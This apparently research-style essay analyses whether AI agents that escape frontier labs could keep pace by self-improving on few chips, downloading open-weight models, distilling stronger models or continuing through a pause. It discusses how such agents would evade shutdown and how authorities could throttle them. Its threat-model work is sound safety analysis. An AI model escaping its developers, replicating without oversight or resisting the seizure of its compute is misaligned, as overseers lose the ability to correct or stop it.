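This gives a rough threshold for how good the agent has to be. In the illustrative case used for the lag, the lab's software efficiency and compute each triple every year. If the agent starts with the lab's software and its compute stays flat, its software has to improve ninefold a year to keep the gap from growing. The last column of the table shows how many times more progress the agent would need to make than a lab would with the same few chips.

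| λ | Agent's rate of progress compared with the lab's | Agent's software gain in a year | Improvement needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/370 | 0.3% | 740 times |
| ¾ | 1/84 | 1.3% | 170 times |
| ½ | 1/19 | 6% | 38 times |
| ¼ | 1/4.4 | 28% | 9 times |

"Strong self-improvement" here means reaching the figure in the last column. An agent that could copy all the lab's software improvements would need only half that figure, because it would have to make up only for the lab's new chips. But the labs may now be progressing twice as fast as in the illustrative case, which would double the figures, measured against what a lab could do before it sped up.

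There is some reason to think λ is low. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that thousands of agents built on similar models arrive at similar solutions, so each additional agent adds less. This would hurt the labs more than an outside agent, which runs fewer copies. But Lambert also expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best human researchers and the time experiments take. An outside agent has no human researchers and can run far fewer experiments.

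Even at λ = ¼, the agent would have to be nine times as good at research as a lab with the same hardware. Such an advantage has no obvious source. At best, the agent runs the same model as the lab, and only until the lab finishes training the next one. Running the older model for longer may not make up the difference. METR (2026) noted in July that newer models seem to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost.

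### A feedback loop that the labs also have

An agent that makes its software more efficient can run more copies of itself on the same chips, and those copies can find the next improvement sooner. If this feedback were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating without new hardware, and a small group might seem able to sustain that acceleration on its own.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures the strength of this feedback with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Its example is an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three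 months and progress slows down.

When *r* = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the pace stays constant. When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even on fixed hardware.

Forethought uses Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. Forethought's own guess for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4, because better scaffolding and new abilities add to the gains from more efficient training.

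It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing, because the historical improvements came while researchers were getting more compute every year. They could run more experiments, and each new scale offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for yet. With fixed hardware, both advantages disappear. Training each new generation of models also takes months, which could slow the loop, though Forethought thinks more efficient training could shorten that time. And *r* has to fall eventually, as software approaches whatever physical limits exist.

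Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. But human researchers still do much of the work, so the feedback also depends on how much a better model helps them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Anthropic's engineers estimated that they had become four times as productive, but even if they were right, that is only about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, and they wrote in September, before METR reported how much Anthropic had sped up.

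A high *r* alone wouldn't favour an outside agent, because the labs can run the same loop on more chips. Suppose *r* is 3, AI does all the research, and a lab's first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The second takes 19 days and the third 12. Under the formula, efficiency would become infinite after 2.7 months, though in practice it would reach some limit first. An outside group with a 370th of the chips would progress 370 times more slowly. Its first doubling would take 31 years, and its efficiency would become infinite after 83 years under the same formula. If research speed grows only with the square root of parallel effort, the group's first doubling still takes 19 months.

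In the long run, a high *r* would even make the outside agent's position worse. By the definition of *r*, a group that has done a 370th of the cumulative research has software 370^*r* times less efficient, which is 19 times if *r* is 0.5, 370 times if it is 1, and about 137,000 times if it is 2. An escaped agent doesn't start that far behind, because it takes the lab's accumulated work with it, but the difference in software moves towards these figures as new research comes to outweigh the old. A small group does better in a field where returns to research diminish quickly, because the leader gains little from having done much more of it.

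### Ideas found on a few chips

One good idea can be worth years of ordinary work, though everything above assumes that research progress is proportional to effort. Some of the best ideas in AI also took very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute for the experiments in the original papers and found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them.

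The most famous of them is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models. The published experiments that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of getting mathematically identical results. Some of these still needed many chips for testing. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training state among machines, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

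These figures leave out failed experiments that were never published, and much of the later work that checked whether the ideas held up in large models. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the computation required also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the typical one would take 10²⁴ operations in 2028. A budget of $100 million a year can rent 4,600 H100s, which could do about 60 projects of that size in a year if they did nothing else. So an outside group would have enough compute to discover something important.

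An outside group is much less likely to discover something before the labs do. If discoveries are proportional to research effort, a lab with 370 times the effort makes 370 discoveries for each one the outside group makes. If they grow with the square root of effort, the lab makes about 19. Because there are several labs, the outside group would need an idea that all of them had missed, and would have to keep it secret.

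The idea would also have to save an extraordinary amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at the training scale typical of notable models in 2023. An innovation that large, the biggest in their study, would roughly offset a 370-fold compute disadvantage until the labs found it too.

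### Whether small-scale gains carry over

That factor of 350 is an extrapolation, and the transformer's advantage was much smaller in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million weights, removing one innovation at a time to measure how much more compute the models needed without it. An earlier study had estimated that software became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 in these small models. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

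They attribute most of the difference to scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly undemanding score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap grew with the size of the training run, whereas most other innovations helped about equally at every size. The factor of 350 is uncertain because it relies on extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, far beyond anything they measured.

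If this pattern continues, some of the labs' improvements will be worth less to an outside agent because its training runs are smaller, so it is too optimistic to assume that the agent could keep up with the labs' software by learning everything they learn. Small tests may also fail to reveal the most valuable ideas. An outside group could drop a method that looked mediocre at its own scale, while a lab that tried the same method on a larger model would see its value.

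However, a group with 4,600 H100s could do several thousand times as many operations in a year as the 2023 training runs in that study's comparison, so it would get the full benefit of the transformer. It would be at a disadvantage only with methods that start to help at still larger scales.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. An AI system with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

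A public competition gives this idea some support. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which METR (2026) describes as a small-scale version of pretraining, people try to train a language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a speedup of about sixfold a year on fixed hardware. This is twice the threefold yearly gain usually estimated for software.

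The competition was also cheap. METR (2026) estimated that it took about 1,650 hours of work, worth roughly $250,000. Two of the most prolific contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At least one of the methods carried over to much larger models. The Muon optimiser, which calculates the corrections to a model's weights, began in the speedrun and is now widely used.

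But many of the early gains came from adopting techniques that others had already developed. From January 2025, when contributors had to invent more of the improvements themselves, training time fell by 57% in about 15 months. Speed roughly doubled each year, but an outside agent with flat compute needs a ninefold gain.

METR also tested how well AI agents could do this research alone. It gave six models a record from March 2026 as a starting point, 32 H100s each, and up to $10,000 to spend on computing and model use over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR roughly estimated that a human contributor would have charged $2,500 for each 1%, so people were still cheaper for all but the first small gains. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements.

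Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, even though the agents supplied all the labour. METR thinks its setup encouraged the agents to run too many experiments. But a better setup would mainly have made the same improvements cheaper, because the agents were running out of ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he thought a few were good, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

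Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples: an agent quickly takes the ones it can reach, and another agent of the same kind can't reach any higher. An outside group could afford thousands of $10,000 runs a year, but most would find the same improvements. The labs have released stronger models since July, which can presumably find further improvements, but the labs run those models too.

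### Rewriting the scaffolding

Agents have made much larger gains by changing the software around a model than by changing how they train it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, and that agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it still worked and could edit code, so even a weak agent could later have a useful descendant.

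After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways of handling long texts, and had started to review their own work. Testing was expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tried each new agent on 10 tasks first and gave the longer tests only to those that did well.

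Other researchers got similar results. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent called SICA whose score on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) places the Huxley-Gödel Machine in the same line of work. This system chooses which agent to modify next based on how well all of that agent's descendants have done. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 tasks, and a later system reached 78.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and can therefore run on a single H100. The later systems used different models, so better scaffolding accounts for only part of the difference in scores.

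The table compares the gains with what the researchers put in.

| Experiment | What changed | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | scaffolding | 15 rounds | 17% to 53% of 50 tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | scaffolding | 80 rounds | 20% to 50% of tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | scaffolding | 80 rounds | 14.2% to 30.7% of tasks |
| METR's speedrun test, Opus 4.8 | training method | up to $10,000 | 1.5% faster training |
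| METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 | training method | up to $10,000 | 1% faster training |
| Human speedrun since January 2025 | training method | about $200,000 of labour | 57% less training time |

The scaffolding results look far better than the others partly because those agents started with so little scaffolding. Programmers had already built many of the tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine had to invent. It did, however, overtake Aider, a popular hand-built tool, on Polyglot. An agent that escapes from a lab would probably have good scaffolding already. The improvements also worked with other models, and Zhang and colleagues published their code, so anyone, including the labs, can use them.

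A private improvement could still help an agent earn more. If better scaffolding lets each copy do 10% more paid work per hour, a group that was only breaking even gets the 10% margin it needs to triple its chips in a year. That would help much more than the 6% a year it could expect from research on its software. The advantage would last until competitors found the same improvement.

Fine-tuning and prompting can produce large gains in particular areas too. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual methods often improved performance in their area as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. In the illustrative case, a fivefold gain equals nearly nine months of a lab's progress, and a 100-fold gain about two years. An outside agent could specialise in a few kinds of work and fall behind more slowly in those, as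 long as the labs didn't specialise in them too.

Agents can already do some of this fine-tuning, and the PostTrainBench benchmark measures how well. Lambert doubts that good scores on it will mean much, because he estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at everything else.

Another obstacle is getting good training data, which chips alone can't provide. The news site Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training models, told the site that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work. For example, to build tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs some of the few people who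 are very good at attacking models. An outside agent would find it hard to hire such people. In programming and mathematics, it could generate its own problems and check the answers automatically, but the labs can do this on a larger scale. It might have better data than the labs only on its own daily work, such as finding customers and recovering lost machines.

### A ceiling on software gains

A small group would also catch up if the leaders ran out of improvements. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some parts of AI software have limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can only get twice as fast. Progress could come in spurts, as AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and then has to wait for progress elsewhere.

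If all the labs' software reached such a ceiling, an outside agent could eventually match it, but its own research would take a long time to get there. Suppose the ceiling is ten times the agent's starting efficiency, and *r* is 1, so that progress neither speeds up nor slows down. If efficiency grows 6% a year, the agent needs about 40 years. At 28% a year, it needs about nine. Copying the labs' software would be much faster.

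Even then, only the software would be equal. The lab would still have 370 times as many chips, which it could use to train larger models. The agent would catch up fully only if larger models stopped being better at the work that mattered. Forethought sees no good reason to expect such a limit just above human ability, since humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. It also expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so later systems should have a lot of room to learn more efficiently.

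## Catching up by copying the frontier

An outside agent with a few thousand chips falls further behind every year if it has to rely on its own research. But several companies publish the weights of models far better than any the agent could train, and it can download and run the newest one. The argument that outside agents fall behind has five premises, and the premise that they can't copy the frontier fits the evidence worst.

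### A lag that stops growing

Suppose an agent switches to the best open-weight model whenever a better one comes out. Between releases its lag grows by a month every month, as before, but each new release brings it down.

In mid-June 2026, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 152 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The frontier had passed that level seven months earlier, and by mid-July the lag had grown to eight months. Then the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 157. The frontier had passed 157 in early March, so the lag fell to about five months once Moonshot released the weights.

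In the illustrative case, the group that trains its own models on chips rented for $100 million a year was 2.7 years behind the frontier, and 4.2 years behind after three more years. A group that downloads open models would be five to eight months behind now, and would still be in three years if the gap between open models and the frontier stays the same.

Copying alone can't take an agent past the frontier, because there is nothing further ahead to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for companies with little compute to compete: finding better methods first, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Only the first can put them ahead, but the other two help because a company that has nearly caught up needs a smaller discovery to take the lead.

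### How far behind the open models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by an average of four months, according to the newest estimate. Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in just 5% of resampled scores. Requiring the open model to have the higher central score raises the average lag to six months. The average was three months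 between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag has stayed fairly steady while the leading labs' compute grew many times over.

These figures probably understate how far open models lag behind. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models that the labs haven't released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers the case in which Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which was 114 days before the company released Fable. If that delay is typical, an agent five months behind the public frontier is almost nine months behind the labs' internal models.

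The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind in hacking as of October 2026, and open models about 7 months behind in a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In May, Anthropic's chief executive put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is still within his range, so Kimi K3 seems to have narrowed the gap more in general ability than in hacking.

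Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. But in the latest period OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, so Opus 4.5 was no longer the leading model when an open one matched it. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

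All these lags measure how long ago the frontier was where the open models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, which is the time a laggard will need to reach today's frontier. The two are about equal for an agent that copies at a steady delay. For the group that trained alone on a fixed number of chips, the backward-looking lag was 2.7 years and the forward-looking gap was 5.4 years.

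### What the newest open models need

Three large open-weight models came out in the last months of 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) describes Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Amazon released Ergo, its first large open-weight model, in December, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

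The table compares them with Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small open model that Alibaba released in April. It lists the fewest H100s that can hold each model at 4 bits per weight. Chips for the large models rent in machines of eight, at October's price of $2.74 an hour per chip.

| Model | Weights | Used per token | Memory at 4 bits | H100s | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 18 GB | 1 | $24,000 |
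| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 525 GB | 8 | $192,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | 8 | $192,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 24 | $576,000 |

A trillion weights barely fit on eight H100s, leaving only about 100 gigabytes for the cache. Mint's minimum for Ergo at 4 bits is four Nvidia GB300 chips, which have about 1,150 gigabytes of memory in total. SpaceX was charging small customers $10 to $12 an hour for each Blackwell chip, so those four would cost $350,000 to $420,000 a year. Two H100 machines have slightly more memory and cost about $380,000 a year. So $400,000 a year is a reasonable estimate for hosting a trillion-weight model. Ergo needs eight Blackwell chips at 8 bits, which would double the cost, and 16 at full precision, which would quadruple it.

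A single agent would waste most of that money, since the same machines can serve dozens of copies at once. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon charges $3 per million tokens written. An agent that wrote 100 tokens a second all year would pay Amazon about $9,500, plus something for the text it reads. Hosting the model would be cheaper only for an agent running at least about 40 such copies. A lone agent could save money by buying from Amazon, but Amazon could then cut it off. The $100 million group doesn't have this problem, because its 4,600 H100s could hold about 190 complete sets of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

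All three large models are far too big for modest hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 44 times the memory of an RTX 5090, while Alibaba's small Qwen model fits on one with room to spare. In April 2026 the Qwen model scored 145, 12 months behind the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion weights, came out the same month and was five months behind. An agent limited to a single GPU was therefore about seven months further behind. The Qwen model was also unusually good for its size, as Google's similarly small Gemma 4 was 15 months behind.

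Small models keep improving. Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a trillion weights, scored 146 in November 2025. Five months later, a Qwen model with a thirtieth as many weights came within about a point of that score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. An agent limited to one gaming card should therefore get better models every few months, but they will still be about a year behind the frontier.

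Estimates of how good the newest large models are depend on who tests them. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Amazon's internal software engineering test, it scored below Ergo, which scored below both of those closed models. Amazon has an interest in Ergo doing well, but the test's tasks were private, so other companies couldn't have trained for them, and open models usually look worse on private tests.

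An agent with chips to spare could train a downloaded model further and try to overtake the company that released it. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on as much text as its earlier K2.5, about 30 trillion tokens, the training would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The $100 million group would need four months to match this, or eight over slow links, with no chips left for work that earns the rent. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro little more than three months after K3, so the group could usually do better by waiting for the next download. Fine-tuning for a few jobs takes much less compute and makes more sense.

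### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on text written by a stronger one, so that it learns to copy how the stronger model solves problems. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so distillation works even with closed models that people can only use through a company's service.

DeepSeek trained smaller "student" models on answers from its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion weights. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a Qwen student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 71.5% and 62.1%. Smaller students did much worse, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

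Distillation is cheap by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Generating that many tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $10 per million output tokens, costs $40,000. Training a 32-billion-weight student on them once takes about 540 H100-hours, or $1,500.

Epoch AI cautiously concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and for a narrow skill by much more, but probably not tenfold across the board. Moonshot's K2.5 roughly fits this. It used about an eleventh of the compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, and scored within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later. If software improves threefold a year, progress over that time accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the elevenfold difference, leaving a factor of six or seven to explain. Distillation may explain much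 of that, but Moonshot's own good ideas or tuning for benchmarks would have the same effect on the score.

An outside agent can't simply subtract these savings from its lag, because the companies whose models it downloads have probably used them already. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. An agent that downloads a model from one of these three companies gets the benefit indirectly and for free.

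Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI expects companies with little compute to need both.

### Published methods

Agents can also learn from what the labs publish. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot released a technical report with the weights, along with some of its fast low-level code and its tools for running agents at scale. The company claims that the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. At a threefold improvement a year, that gain equals ten months of software progress, free to anyone who can use it.

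Knowing that something can work makes it easier to reproduce, and people have sometimes reproduced a breakthrough quickly without being told how it worked. A small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute.

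A published method helps only those who can then carry out the training, which may take another three months while the labs keep advancing. Written accounts also leave out a lot. MiniMax and Z.ai can read everything the field publishes, yet they still spend far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. The labs read the same papers, so a published method does little to close the gap between a group with few chips and one with many.

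Mistral's example shows roughly how much hardware is enough for a company that already has the methods. It trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Exame. Those are equivalent to about 9,500 H100s, only twice as many as the $100 million group could rent. Mistral also had its own data centres, years of experience and researchers who could work openly. An outside agent would find it far easier to download Large 4 than to repeat the training.

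Stolen weights would give an agent a lab's newest model with no lag, but the agent would fall behind as soon as the lab trained a better one.

### A successor with other goals

An agent that changes models replaces itself, whereas a company that does so only replaces a tool. If an escaped Claude model downloads Kimi and hands over its machines, for example, Kimi becomes the agent running on them. The notes, accounts and scaffolding carry over, but the original agent's goals may not, because training shapes a model's goals along with its abilities, and both are stored in the weights.

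If the agent cares what happens after a new model replaces it, it faces much the same problem as the labs, which is to make a more capable system pursue the goals of a less capable one. It could leave instructions or fine-tune the new model on examples of its own behaviour, but it couldn't be sure that either would keep working through months without supervision. Training a successor itself wouldn't avoid the problem, since that also produces new weights. Better scaffolding carries little risk because it doesn't change the weights, but it would reduce the lag less than a new model would.

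The agent could instead stay in charge and give the hard work to the stronger model. The agent would then be checking work it couldn't do itself, and it might not notice if the stronger model began to pursue a different goal.

This may not hold agents back much. Developers train open models to follow the instructions of whoever runs them, so a successor might carry on the old agent's project without sharing its goals. Some agents may also have no lasting goals to protect, and Anthropic found no sign of such goals in the first three incidents it investigated in 2026.

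Segerie's reasoning about natural selection applies here too. Agents that switch to better models will tend to earn more than those that refuse, so they will make up a growing share of the population, whatever the first agents' goals were. The population of outside agents could then stay a few months behind the frontier, even as any particular escaped model fell another year behind each year. This would somewhat reassure people who fear one particular model's goals, but it would do very little to reassure those who fear unsupervised agents in general.

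### If the labs close up or open releases end

The lag stays roughly fixed only while someone keeps releasing strong models. If the leading labs stopped publishing research, open developers would need longer to work out what the labs had done. If each advance took them three months longer, an outside agent's lag would grow by three months once and then hold steady, as long as open developers still worked everything out eventually.

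Withholding models has a larger effect. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* mentioned in December that Anthropic had "hit the brakes on its next model". If a lab keeps its best model internal for six months, competitors can't distil it, and the lab can use it to speed up its own research. Outside agents might then fall further behind the unreleased models even if their gap to the models on sale looks unchanged.

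Developers can also hold back a single ability. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the released model solved 81% of the problems in a hard hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre. An agent that downloaded the released model would be further behind in hacking than in ordinary programming.

If open releases ended, agents would keep the weights they already had, since nobody can recall a downloaded file, but their lag would then grow by almost a year every year. An agent that was six months behind at the last release would be nearly two and a half years behind two years later, minus any progress it made through its own research.

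That would require every company with a strong open model to stop releasing them, and companies often change their minds. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones, then said it would eventually release open versions. Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed, while Baidu became more open after DeepSeek's success. A partial end to releases would still matter. In June 2026 Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra was 14 months behind the frontier, twice as far behind as GLM-5.2. If the Chinese companies had stopped releasing models then, an agent that had to rely on Nvidia's would eventually have been about 14 months behind too. Ergo has since made American open models stronger.

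Open developers might also keep publishing their models but fall further behind the leading labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If the leading labs' advantage over such companies grew by another factor of ten, then by the formula from the illustrative case, every model those companies released would lag about a year further behind, as would any agent that depended on those models. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen in the next few years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

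## If the labs slow down or stop

The argument that outside agents fall behind depends on the labs continuing to advance. In 2024 there was little reason to doubt that they would. But in the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading labs called for slower progress, and some of their employees wanted training to stop. An outside agent is not party to any agreement between the labs, so it could keep improving while they slowed down or stopped.

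### Catching up with a frozen frontier

The group that rents 4,600 H100s for $100 million a year has a 370th of a leading lab's effective compute. If its compute stays flat and its software triples in efficiency every year, it would need about 5.4 years to reach today's frontier. By then it will have caught up if the labs freeze their models now, but if they keep improving them, they will be far ahead again.

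Seizing nine in ten of the group's chips delays it by only ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. Repeated seizures work much better than a single raid. If the group's compute halves every year, catching up takes nearly 15 years. If it falls by two-thirds every year, the loss of chips cancels out the better software and the group never catches up. The authorities would then have to shut down about 9% of its machines each month, plus enough to offset any it adds.

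Few people expect the labs to hold back for 5.4 years. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back for several years, but that a ban lasting decades would be hard to sustain. After a two-year pause, the group's software would be nine times better, but the group would still face a roughly 41-fold gap.

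But the 5.4 years apply to a group that trains its models from scratch. An agent that left a lab with the newest weights just before the pause has nothing to catch up on, and any improvement it makes puts it ahead.

An agent on an open-weight model would need something in between. If its model is five months behind, that means 2.5 times less effective compute in the illustrative case. The agent could make up the difference by training the model further, which requires no new ideas. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, this would take the group about six months, or a year over slow links. If the labs had been progressing at twice the illustrative pace, the same five months would mean a factor of about 6, and the extra training would take between 21 months and three and a half years. Both estimates are optimistic for the agent, because they assume that further training helps as much as the original training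 did and that the agent doesn't need to use any chips to earn the rent. They are still well below 5.4 years.

Outside agents could catch up even faster by downloading published weights for free. If a pause covered only the American labs, Chinese developers could keep publishing weights until their models matched, and then passed, the best American ones. Matching them might take longer than five months, because the Chinese developers could no longer learn from new American models.

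### Software progress that a pause would also stop

The threefold yearly gain is the weakest assumption in the 5.4-year figure. Much of that progress comes from the labs, and much of the rest from companies and universities that publish their methods. If a pause stopped all this research, outside agents would get only the improvements they could discover on their own chips.

The table shows how much this matters. A lower λ means extra research effort adds less, because more of it is duplicated.

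| Source of outside software progress | Yearly gain | Time to close a gap of 370 | Time with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs, open research and the agents | 3 times | 5.4 years | 7.5 years |
| Mostly volunteers and academics | 2 times | 8.5 years | 12 years |
| Only the agents, λ = ¼ | 28% | 24 years | 58 years |
| Only the agents, λ = ½ | 6% | about 100 years | about 450 years |

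The twofold gain is based on progress in the NanoGPT speedrun since January 2025. The speedrun is one small task, so it is only weak evidence of what researchers could do without the labs.

Losing chips hurts an agent much more when it has to do its own research. With a tenth of the compute, it starts further behind, can run fewer copies of itself to come up with ideas, and has fewer chips to test them on.

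Which row applies depends on what the pause covers. Research on algorithms is harder to stop than large training runs. Chips are expensive and come from a few suppliers, but a new method may fit in a short paper, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. Carlsmith argues that a long pause might not hold, partly because a ban on algorithmic research would be hard to verify. He also wants safety research to continue during a pause, with AI doing much of it. Some of that work would also make models more capable. So a realistic pause would probably leave outside agents between the first two rows in the early years, and near the bottom of the table only if governments suppressed open research too.

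### Pausing the labs and throttling the agents

In the 2024 exchange, Segerie pointed out that outside agents could keep developing while the labs paused. He thought the crux was how long the agents would take to become frightening. Greenblatt agreed with Ngo that replicating agents weren't a very compelling danger on their own, but he feared that people might want to slow down and that the agents might then outpace the labs.

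Ngo answered that a world able to pause could also throttle the agents. His comparison was that if the United States and China had enough political will to stop racing each other, they could also deal with North Korea, for example through Chinese pressure.

Greenblatt accepted that this would reduce the risk, but not that it would remove it. An outside agent needs no human employees, so it is harder to track and shut down than a company. He guessed that a serious attempt to slow down would be 20% less likely to work if powerful agents were at large. He didn't say whether he meant a fifth or 20 percentage points, which would lower an even chance of success to 40% or 30% respectively.

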